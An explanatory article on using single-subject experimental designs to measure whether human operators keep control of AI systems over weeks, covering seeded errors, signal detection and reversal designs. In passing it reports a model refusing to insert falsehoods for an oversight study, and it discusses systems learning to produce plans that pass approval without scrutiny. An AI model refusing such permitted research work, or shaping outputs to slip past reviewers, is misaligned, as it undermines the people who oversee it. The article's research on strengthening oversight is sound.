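# Single-subject designs for studying long-term human oversight of AI systems

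## What a single-subject design is and why to study one operator at a time

A single-subject design is an experiment on one person. The researcher measures that person many times, changes one condition at a planned moment and checks whether the measurements change with it. The design compares the same person's results under two conditions, while a conventional trial compares two groups of people. Psychologists, education researchers and doctors have used these designs for decades, under names such as single-case experimental design and N-of-1 trial. An ordinary repeated-measures experiment typically takes one measurement from each person under each condition, whereas a single-case design takes many (Laraway, Snycerski and colleagues, 2024, *An Introduction to Single-Case Experimental Designs for Applied Human Factors and Ergonomics*).

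An operator is someone who uses an AI system and whose job includes noticing and correcting its errors. An operator has control when they notice that the AI is wrong and stop or correct it in time. They may be able to do this on their first day with a new system but not in week six, and an experiment that tests many people once each cannot detect that change.

### What oversight asks of an operator

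Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding levels. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that the pair does better than either would separately. Control, as defined above, is mostly error detection. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise reserves "effective" for involvement that tangibly improves outcomes, so sitting at the screen and signing things off is not enough.

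The EU's AI Act makes this a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively during use, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, according to an annotated copy of *Article 14* that includes the 2026 amendments.

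One reason to study an operator for weeks is that overseeing an AI agent may wear down the abilities the work requires, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. AI agents carry out many steps of a task on their own and occasionally stop to ask for approval. To judge these requests well, the user has to know the task as an expert would, remember the agent's plan and keep track of what it has already done. Those abilities depend on practice, which the user loses when the agent does the work. The user also receives a steady stream of requests, most of them harmless, and starts approving them out of habit. They add that if developers train the system on those approvals, it can learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer" and trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne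 Bainbridge, who in 1983 described how automation leaves people least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

This is a position paper that draws on varied evidence, including older research on automation, users' own accounts of losing focus, and a study of brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of this evidence tracks one operator's control from week to week. Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while they unfold. That is a fair point about the difficulty of overseeing an agent, but it doesn't settle whether operators adapt over time. An operator's control might fall and stay low, as pessimists expect, or fall and then recover, as optimists expect,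 and a single test in week two would give the same result in either case.

### A month with a car that half drives itself

The closest month-long records are of people driving partly automated cars. In *Rinse and repeat*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo sedans to 29 volunteers for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, which steers within the lane and maintains speed and following distance while the driver remains responsible for everything. Analysts used video to code how much of their time on limited-access roads drivers spent handling a phone, eating, grooming or fiddling with the car's controls.

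| Group | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Distraction more than tripled in groups A and B, but in group C it was high from the start and barely changed. The last two columns should be read with some caution, because the 24.7% for group B comes from about 36 minutes of driving in total by ten people. The odds of distraction in that group rose by a factor of 4.4 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.8). In group A they rose by a factor of 3.3, but the interval (0.96 to 11.2) just includes 1, which would mean no change. No one can say why group C differed, because Volvo dealers had updated the software between groups and the researchers had changed their recruitment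 criteria and training.

Group A is the ten Volvo drivers from an earlier, much-quoted study. According to the correction now attached to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), these drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show disengagement after a month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The 2024 analysis also has a ratio of about 17, but it compares Pilot Assist with unassisted driving in the last two weeks. With Pilot Assist, the odds of hands-free driving were about 9.6 times as high late in the month as early on.

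A second trial followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the rate of first reminders to pay attention rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to quiet the reminder before it escalated, and they looked away from the road around the alerts more than before, so the fall in escalated warnings did not mean they had become more attentive.

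Both trials measured attention, but neither tested whether a driver would have caught a steering error, so they support the worry about control without confirming it. Every driver also went from less experience to more, and nothing was switched back, so the effects of the automation can't be separated from those of anything else that changed over the month.

### Predict, change one thing, repeat

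Single-subject designs deal with that last problem by making a prediction and testing whether a change makes it fail. In an invented example, an operator reviews an AI system's draft reports, and each session the researcher plants ten known faults, called seeded errors, to see how many the operator catches. For two weeks the operator catches about six out of ten, with no upward or downward trend. These results are the baseline, which describes the operator's present performance and predicts that the operator will keep catching about six if nothing changes. The researcher then adds a forced pause before each approval and alters nothing else. If the operator catches eight or nine in the next sessions, the prediction has failed, and the pause is the most likely cause.

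One failure is weak evidence, though. Laraway and colleagues advise against stopping after one baseline and one intervention, because that doesn't rule out several rival explanations. The vendor may have released a better model that same week, making errors easier to see. The operator may already have been improving. Or a manager may have ordered the pause after an unusually bad week, and the next week would have looked better anyway (regression to the mean).

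So the researcher removes the pause. If the score falls back to six, any rival explanation has to account for both changes, including why the second came just as the researcher removed the pause. Restoring the pause gives a third test. By convention, researchers say an effect has been demonstrated only after three such tests, at three different times, show that the measure changes when, and only when, the condition does. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews evidence for the US Department of Education, also treats replication within the experiment as central, and lists three ways to get it: introducing and withdrawing the condition, alternating it repeatedly, or staggering its start.

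Repeating a planned change makes it less likely that outside events explain the results. Suppose that in any given week there is a one-in-ten chance of an outside event large enough to shift the operator's score. The chance that such events coincide with all three of three planned changes is one in a thousand, and smaller still if each shift must also go in the predicted direction. This rough calculation holds only if the events are independent of the schedule. A supervisor who drops by whenever the pause is turned on would spoil all three tests.

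A baseline can slope and still be useful, but the direction of the slope matters. If the operator's score is already rising when the pause begins, a further rise is little evidence that the pause had an effect. If the score is falling, as Mitchell and her co-authors would expect, and starts to rise when the pause begins, the evidence is stronger than it would be with a flat baseline, provided the baseline was long enough to show that the decline was real.

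Three families of design put this logic to work.

A reversal design has four phases: baseline, aid, baseline, aid. Each phase is a run of consecutive sessions under one condition, and researchers write the sequence as ABAB. The design comes from behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that grew out of B. F. Skinner's laboratory studies of how consequences shape behaviour.

In a multiple-baseline design, researchers measure several baselines in parallel and introduce the aid at a different time in each, so nobody has to give it up. Each baseline is called a tier and usually comes from one operator. Laraway and colleagues ask for at least three tiers. Behaviour analysts devised the design in the 1960s for effects they could not or should not undo.

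An N-of-1 trial switches one person back and forth between conditions in random order (*Experimental Design When N Equals One*, 2026). The design comes from medicine, where doctors use it for chronic conditions in which patients respond so differently that an average helps little, according to *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026).

### What a group average hides

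Daza's point about averages also applies to operators. The six invented operators below each face 20 seeded errors in week 1 and another 20 in week 6.

| Operator | Caught in week 1 | Caught in week 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 | +4 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 | +3 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | +2 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| 6 | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| Average | 14 | 14 | 0 |

A study that compared the two averages would find no effect of six weeks' use. But if the employer needs every operator to catch at least 13, one operator fell short in week 1 and three others fell short in week 6.

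The table also shows why two measurements per person are not enough. An operator whose true rate is 70% will catch between 12 and 16 errors out of 20 in roughly four weeks out of five, with the variation due to luck alone. All but one of the scores above lie in that range. Operator 4 may have lost much control or may have had one lucky week and one unlucky one, and only more sessions can show which.

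An average can also mislead in the opposite way, when one person accounts for most of it. In the Tesla trial, Autopilot locked drivers out a total of 16 times for ignoring warnings too long, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same driver. In the Volvo trial, one driver, who liked to steer with a leg, accounted for 87% of group C's hands-free driving with adaptive cruise control in the last two weeks.

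A regulator who wants to know how a whole profession is doing still needs an average over many operators, and Laraway and colleagues concede that results from one case may not carry over to others. But someone deciding whether a particular operator should keep checking a particular system needs an average over that operator's own sessions.

### Exposure and remedy

Researchers can ask two questions about such an operator, which are easy to confuse. The exposure question is whether weeks of AI use erode the operator's control. The remedy question is whether some aid, such as feedback on missed errors or a forced pause, restores it.

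An experimenter can start and stop a remedy far more easily than exposure to AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it measured how much AI speeds up programmers. It randomly assigned more than 800 tasks, from 57 experienced developers, to be done with or without AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse, but METR mainly blames rising expectations of what AI can do. METR was measuring speed rather than human control, but an exposure study would face the same reluctance, and it would need people to work without AI for weeks rather than an afternoon.

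Even if an operator is willing to work without the AI, a reversal design needs the effect to reverse, and removing the AI will not quickly restore a skill that its use has eroded. A baseline from before any AI use is also hard to get, because many operators will have used AI for months before a study begins. Most of the Volvo drivers, by contrast, had never driven a car with adaptive cruise control, so the researchers could observe them from their first use. An exposure study probably has the best chance with an employer that is introducing a system for the first time and could stagger the start dates.

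A forced pause, by contrast, can be a software setting that the researcher turns on one week and off the next, while the operator keeps the AI and the job. Mitchell and her co-authors list similar aids, such as asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, or prompting them at high-stakes moments to say what evidence would change their mind. They separate aids that engage a person in the moment from those that maintain skill over time, like regular practice without AI. The distinction matters for design because some of the effect of practice remains after the practice stops.

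Showing that a remedy helps does not show that prolonged exposure weakened the operator's control. If a forced pause raises an operator's score in week six, the pause helps, but it might have helped just as much on the first day, before any control could have been lost. A researcher therefore needs early measurements to claim that the pause restored control.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a single-subject experiment on a person overseeing an AI system. Laraway and colleagues offer a general introduction whose examples include student pilots working through checklists and construction crews learning to spot hazards, but not AI oversight. *Physics Is All You Need* (2026) is closer in subject, describing one physicist who supervised an AI agent as it developed scientific software. But it is a case study in which no one switched any condition, and the physicist stepped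 in only after the agent had been stuck for several sessions. We cannot tell from the record how many errors went unnoticed while the agent seemed to be doing well.

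## Measuring whether an operator keeps control

To run any of these designs, a researcher needs a score to plot every working day for weeks. Ordinary work rarely provides one, because an error the operator missed looks the same in a log as a sound output the operator rightly approved. The researcher therefore doesn't know how many errors the AI made and can't calculate what share of them the operator caught.

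A good daily measure rises and falls with the operator's control and stays level when something else changes, such as the difficulty of the day's work or the version of the AI. It also has to capture enough events each day to be worth plotting. Researchers have five main candidates.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of the AI's requests or outputs that the operator accepts | How often the AI is right; the type of request; software settings |
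| Override rate | Share of outputs that the operator stops, edits or rejects | How often the AI is wrong; impatience; a change of plan |
| Review time | Time spent on each output | Length of the output; the interface; a pause built into the software |
| Self-report | Operator's rating of their own confidence or care | Mood; how the person uses rating scales; knowing which phase it is |
| Seeded errors caught | Share of planted faults flagged, with the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged | Difficulty and number of the faults; expecting them |

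### Approvals and interruptions

Approval rates are easy to collect because software logs approvals automatically, but they do not measure whether an operator rejects the right requests. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them faulty. If one operator rejects exactly those 30 and another rejects 30 at random, both have an approval rate of 97%, although the second catches only about one faulty request on average.

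Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users approve by reflex. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so an operator's approval rate could drop simply because a project moved from running commands to planning.

Better evidence of the reflex comes from a test on 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own automatic check, but the method is sound in one important respect, since the researchers knew which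 request was bad. One dangerous command per tester is far too few for studying individuals, though. Each tester's record is a single catch or miss, and the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers.

Approval also changes with experience, and the change is hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so fewer manual approvals don't necessarily mean that they had stopped checking. Anthropic explains that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That's plausible, but the figures compare newer users with experienced ones, and people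 who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session.

More interruptions don't prove that an operator has more control. When Claude sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An override rate should fall when the AI makes fewer mistakes, whether or not the operator keeps control.

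An operator who lets an agent do more between prompts does not necessarily have less control over it. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt from a user rated as expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. The rating depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some of the link between expertise and success may come from how expertise was rated. Still, someone who knows what the agent should be doing may have good reason to check in less often.

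A product update can also make a measure unusable. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. A researcher who had chosen approval rate as a measure in July could have lost it halfway through the experiment.

### Feeling vigilant and catching faults

Review time seems more useful, since an operator who spends two seconds on a long report has not read it. But it can't show whether a forced pause works, because the pause lengthens review time whether or not the operator reads anything. Faster review is also not always worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but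 their accuracy did not meaningfully change, so measuring only speed or confidence would have made the interface look like a success.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) compares most of these measures on the same people. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each built six small programs with a coding agent, which wrote its code straight into the file. Each participant received correct code twice, code with a silent defect twice (a fault that still passed the automatic checks), and code with a visible failure twice (a fault that made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem). Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing the work in, they could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were and how thoroughly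 they had checked.

They readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The fix rate rose with self-rated Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants' confidence ratings gave almost no warning of unfixed defects. Of the 43 silent defects that participants failed to fix, 34 (79%) came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5. The ratings also barely reflected the large differences in difficulty between tasks. On the hardest task, merging overlapping class times, one participant in twelve fixed the defect, and average confidence was 4.08. On the easiest, a billing program, nine in twelve fixed it, and average confidence was 4.50.

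Most of the people who missed a defect had made some effort to check the work. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but they examined a risk that the task really posed in only 40, and produced evidence that would have exposed the defect in 35. In the billing program, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In five cases participants had evidence of the defect but didn't understand it, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A researcher who counted tests run or questions asked would have rated many of the failures as careful oversight.

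Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared them with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who rated themselves higher than others did not tend to check more. This favours single-subject designs and makes a one-question daily rating worth collecting as a secondary measure. It would be a weak main measure, because operators usually know whether the aid is on and may rate themselves accordingly.

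Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that slower checking catches more defects. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measures reliably distinguished tasks where the defect was caught from those where it was missed.

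That leaves seeded errors as the best main measure. *Looks Fine to Me* shows what such a measure can reveal, but not how to follow one operator over time, since each participant encountered only two silent defects, in one session. It also defines success only by defects fixed, so needlessly rewriting correct code would not have counted against a participant.

### How many seeded errors make a data point

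A day's score is a small sample of what the operator can do. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the operator flags. If the operator's true hit rate is *p* and the researcher plants *n* errors, the standard error of the day's score, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the true hit rate is 0.70, the standard error of the estimated hit rate is 0.145 with 10 seeded errors, 0.102 with 20 and 0.072 with 40. Halving the standard error takes four times as many seeded errors.

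With ten faults a day, a drop in the score from eight on Monday to five on Tuesday means very little. But each phase contains many sessions, so the researcher can rely on the phase average instead. Ten sessions with ten faults each give an average with a standard error of 0.046, the same as one session with 100 faults, and they also let the researcher see whether the score was drifting.

These figures assume that all the faults are equally hard and that catches are independent. A bad night's sleep breaks the second assumption because it lowers the chance of catching each fault that day. If the faults vary in difficulty, the score can change even when the operator doesn't. Suppose an operator catches 75% of one type of fault and 8% of another, the rates for the easiest and hardest tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*. The expected score out of ten is 4.2 with five faults of each type, but 5.5 with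 seven easy faults and three hard ones.

### Missing more or objecting less

An operator who flags every output has a perfect hit rate but hasn't distinguished bad outputs from sound ones. The researcher therefore also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the operator wrongly flags. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a test they are developing of how well people work with AI. They note that scoring only hits would reward suspicion, so they include true but surprising statements alongside the errors and score responses to both.

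They analyse the two rates with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell faulty from sound outputs from how readily they object. Imagine that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the operator. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the amount of suspicion it takes to make the operator object, measured from the midpoint between the averages. With hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*,

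*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.80) is 0.84. A positive criterion means that the operator is reluctant to object, and a negative one that they object readily.

A hypothetical operator catches 80% of errors in week 1 and 60% in week 6. The table below gives two possible explanations.

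| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Week 6, if slower to object | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Week 6, if approving a quarter of outputs unread | 0.60 | 0.075 | 1.69 | 0.59 |

Either way, the operator now misses twice as many errors and has less control, even if *d′* is unchanged. But the remedy depends on the cause, which the hit rate alone doesn't reveal. An operator who still discriminates as well as before but has become more reluctant to object may need an easier way to raise a doubt. One who approves outputs without reading them may need the forced pause.

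Airport baggage screeners have shown the first pattern, at least over hours. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (2007), Ghylin, Drury and colleagues analysed records of 66 working screeners who searched simulated X-ray images for weapons and bombs for four hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first. Hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth. Sensitivity, measured with a related index called *A′*, did not change significantly, so the researchers concluded that the screeners' criterion had shifted.

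Their timing data complicate that conclusion, because the screeners also spent less time searching each image as the hours passed. Someone who searches less will find fewer real threats and raise fewer false alarms. Ghylin and colleagues accept both explanations, but they multiplied the published rates by an undisclosed constant for security reasons, so nobody can use those rates to check how much each explanation contributes. The screeners also worked without breaks, and in other inspection studies breaks have reduced or prevented the decline.

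A steady *d′* can also hide changes that cancel out. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* attributes performance over time to more mental lapses, fewer guesses that a signal was present, and less noise in people's judgements, whose effects on responses partly offset one another. The review *The vigilance decrement* reports that after 75 years of research there is still no good agreement about how changes in vigilance affect detection. It's therefore safer to treat *d′* and *c* as descriptions of an operator's answers than as measures of their state of mind.

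A higher criterion may be sensible. In Peh and colleagues' formula, the best threshold for objecting depends on the odds that an output is sound and on the consequences of misses and false alarms. If the AI's error rate falls from one in ten to one in fifty, the odds that an output is sound rise from 9:1 to 49:1. If the consequences stay the same, the operator should then want more evidence before objecting. On this measure, an operator who has noticed that the AI is improving will look much like one who has grown complacent.

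Daily values of *d′* are noisy. With 10 seeded errors and 40 sound outputs a day, the week 1 figure of 2.12 would have a standard error of about 0.53 if it came from a single day. Pooling five days reduces this to 0.24, but the difference between two pooled weeks still has a standard error of about 0.35, so a real change of half a unit could still produce the near-identical values in the table. A sensible plan is to plot hits and false alarms every day and calculate *d′* and *c* only for whole weeks or phases.

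Perfect scores need a small correction, because *z*(1) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use the usual one, which adds half a hit to the numerator and one fault to the denominator, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5/11, or 0.955, and twenty out of twenty becomes 0.976. A perfect day therefore gives a higher *d′* when there are more faults to find, so the number of faults should be the same in every phase.

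### Seeding changes what the operator does

The idea that finding things keeps people looking goes back to the psychologist J. G. Holland. *A vigilance-like decrement without vigilance* (Riddick, 1969) describes Holland's experiments of 1957 and 1958. People sat in the dark and reported whenever a pointer moved, but they could see it only by pressing a key that briefly lit it, so each press counted as a look. The pattern of presses over time resembled that of animals working for food on the same schedule. Holland proposed that each detection rewards looking, just as food rewards an animal's response. If so, people who rarely find anything will look less.

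An obvious objection is that the procedure produced the result, since people don't normally press a key to see a dial, and reward schedules might control key presses without controlling glances. Riddick adds that Holland reported a decline in detections in only one experiment, which used brief signals at the same intervals as a well-known earlier vigilance test.

Riddick dropped the extra step and tested two pigeons on those intervals. The birds pecked for grain that was available for only a second at a time, and the share of rewards they obtained fell over a two-hour session, much as detections do in people. One bird pecked less as time went on, while the other's pecks became less effective. So a schedule of rare, brief rewards can produce such a decline by itself. An experiment on two pigeons can't show whether human glances follow the same rule as pecks.

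Hogan, Bell and Olson (2009), in *A Preliminary Investigation of the Reinforcement Function of Signal Detections*, used a computerised baggage-screening task, which is closer to the job in question. They compared a schedule that planted a signal every six minutes on average with one that planted none. People searched more when there were signals to find (*F*(1, 20) = 14.0, *p* = .001), whether they were watching a dial or X-ray images of bags. Hogan and colleagues measured the rate of searching, not the share of threats caught, but they suggest that employers could use planted signals to reduce screeners' errors.

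If they are right, seeding itself helps the operator. A test of a forced pause can still work if seeding is the same with and without the pause, although seeding could raise the baseline so far that the pause has little left to add. Seeding is a bigger problem for the exposure question, which is whether weeks of AI use wear down an operator's control, because a researcher who plants ten errors a day may be keeping the operator alert.

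Rare targets are also easier to miss. Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when no more than one item in ten contains one. In their own experiment, 141 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Accuracy, measured as hits minus false alarms, was 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when a tenth did. Because of this rare-target effect, an operator tested with many seeded errors will probably perform better than they do in ordinary work, where the AI may err once in several hundred outputs.

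The effect is also hard to remove. Peltier and Becker review attempts that included slowing people down, pairing them up and letting them correct a hasty answer. Most of these failed or did not replicate in later studies. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback did raise detection, but they also raised false alarms, which suggests that people changed their criterion for reporting a target. Seeding might shift an operator's criterion in the same way, and researchers could detect this only by measuring the false-alarm rate.

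*Looks Fine to Me* hints that people react quickly to being tested. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the rise. One participant, who had failed a task, said the result suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Just six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to keep visible failures from clustering in one phase.

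### Planting errors in practice

The seeding rate is a compromise between precision and realism. Ten faults require 100 outputs at a rate of one in ten and 500 at one in fifty. At the lower rate, an operator who reviews 100 outputs a day produces one data point a week. A study of a remedy can usually accept the higher rate, because it tests whether the score changes when the aid does. An exposure study has more reason to use the lower rate. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, people who did well with frequent targets also tended to do well with rare ones (a correlation of 0.67), so results at the higher rate are of some use as a guide to rare errors. The rate should stay fixed across phases, and the faults should fall at irregular points in the session.

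To match difficulty, the researcher can build a bank of faults before the study starts, sort them by type and by how often other people catch them in a trial run, and give every session the same mix. Drawing each session's faults at random within each type keeps the harder ones from clustering in one phase. The trial run has to be large enough to reveal differences in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues piloted their tasks and still didn't foresee a range from 8% to 75%. No fault should appear twice, and over the weeks the operator may learn to recognise even new faults as planted.

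Asking the AI to make the mistakes is unreliable. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about the material, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planted error. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. These are of kinds that published studies have found in AI summaries, such as omissions and unsupported additions. When the model had both a faulty draft and the source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. An operator who pastes the output into a second AI may therefore score perfectly without reading it. The researcher has to decide before the first session whether that counts as control, and the rule must not change between phases.

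Sessions need to be scored by someone who doesn't know which phase they came from. An operator who rejects a faulty report because of its tone has not caught the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers were language models, therefore records a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the criterion that the output violated. The same rule suits human operators. In that study, human annotators labelled a sample of the reasons without knowing the condition. A second scorer should mark part of the record, and published standards specify how closely the two must agree. Scorers also have to check flags on outputs that nobody tampered with, because some will be real AI errors, and counting those as false alarms would penalise the operator for catching them.

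Operators should agree to all this beforehand. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under study, which is defensible for one paid session in a test environment. In a study that lasts weeks in someone's job, the operator should know that planted errors will appear, roughly how often, who will see the scores and how to withdraw. They needn't know where the errors are. Expecting errors will probably make operators more watchful, but it does so in every phase. Operators would have a reason to flag everything if their employer could use the scores in a performance review, so individual results should stay with the researchers unless the operator agrees otherwise.

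The last rule, which allows no exceptions, is that no planted error may reach anyone who could act on it. In Anthropic's test, only the text on the screen was false, and approving it never ran anything dangerous. For reports or code, the software can hold each approved output and replace any faulty version with the original before releasing it, while keeping a log so that the researcher can account for every planted error at the end of the session. The operator also needs a way to find out immediately whether an alarming output was planted, so that nobody shuts down a real process because of a planted error or dismisses a real error as a test. If the work can't wait for the replacement step, the researcher can plant errors in copies of finished work and have the operator review those.

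## Reversal designs: adding an aid, removing it and adding it again

Once a researcher has a daily score, they can test an aid on one operator with a reversal design (A-B-A-B), which Laraway and colleagues call a withdrawal design. In an invented example, a code reviewer supervises an AI agent that submits 200 small changes a day, and the researcher plants errors in 20 of them. The aid is a rule that the reviewer must write down why a change is sound before approving it. The study runs for 24 working days, six in each phase.

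### Fixing the aid and the measure

The researcher first has to define the aid exactly. For example, the software might keep the approve button inactive until the reviewer has typed a sentence naming what they checked. The researcher also has to decide in advance whether "looks fine" is acceptable, and should log every entry so that readers can see whether the reviewer used the aid as intended.

Everything except the aid should stay the same across phases. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022) rejects studies in which some other feature, such as the setting or session length, always changes with the condition.

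Writing 180 reasons at 20 seconds each adds an hour to the session, so the researcher can't hold both the number of changes and the session length constant. Fixing the number of changes makes more sense because it keeps the planted errors at 20 a day. But the researcher is then testing the writing and an extra hour of work together. To find out whether the writing itself matters, the researcher would need further phases that replace it with a silent pause of the same length.

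The scoring must also be identical in every phase. A catch should always mean that the reviewer rejected the change and named the fault. Reviewers write reasons only in the B phases, so a scorer who searched those reasons for signs that the reviewer had noticed a fault would find them only there.

The false-alarm rate is especially important with this aid because the aid may make the reviewer more willing to reject changes. Normally, approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation, but with the aid both take writing. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes without the aid, or 9 a day. If that rose to 17%, or about 30 a day, the whole improvement in the first two phases below could come from the reviewer rejecting more changes, without getting any better at telling good code from bad. In this example, the rate stays near 5% throughout.

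| Phase | Days | Planted errors caught each day, out of 20 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, no aid | 1–6 | 12, 9, 14, 11, 13, 10 | 11.5 |
| B1, written reason | 7–12 | 15, 18, 16, 14, 17, 17 | 16.2 |
| A2, no aid | 13–18 | 11, 14, 13, 10, 14, 11 | 12.2 |
| B2, written reason | 19–24 | 16, 19, 15, 18, 16, 17 | 16.8 |

### What each change of phase adds

The usual advice is to change the condition only once the scores in the current phase are fairly consistent. *Single-Subject Research*, a textbook chapter, calls this the steady state strategy and credits it to Sidman (1960). In the first baseline, the reviewer's daily scores range from 9 to 14, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 if the reviewer had exactly the same chance of catching every error, so waiting longer would not make the scores any smoother. The researcher should look for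 drift instead, and there is hardly any, as the first three days average 11.7 and the last three 11.3.

Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues (2010), in *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation*, say that researchers should be ready to defend ending a baseline before five data points or on an outlier. If the aid is introduced after a bad day, regression to the mean can look like an effect of the aid. It's safer to write down, before day 1, the rule for ending the baseline.

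After the researcher adds the aid, the score rises to 15 on day 7 and averages 16.3 over the first three days with it. Kratochwill and colleagues find a quick change like this more convincing than a slow one, unless the researcher predicted a delay.

An A-B study would stop here. Tate, Perdices and colleagues (2016), in *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*, class it as only quasi-experimental because it does not rule out other explanations. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of a stop-smoking programme that starts just as cigarette prices rise.

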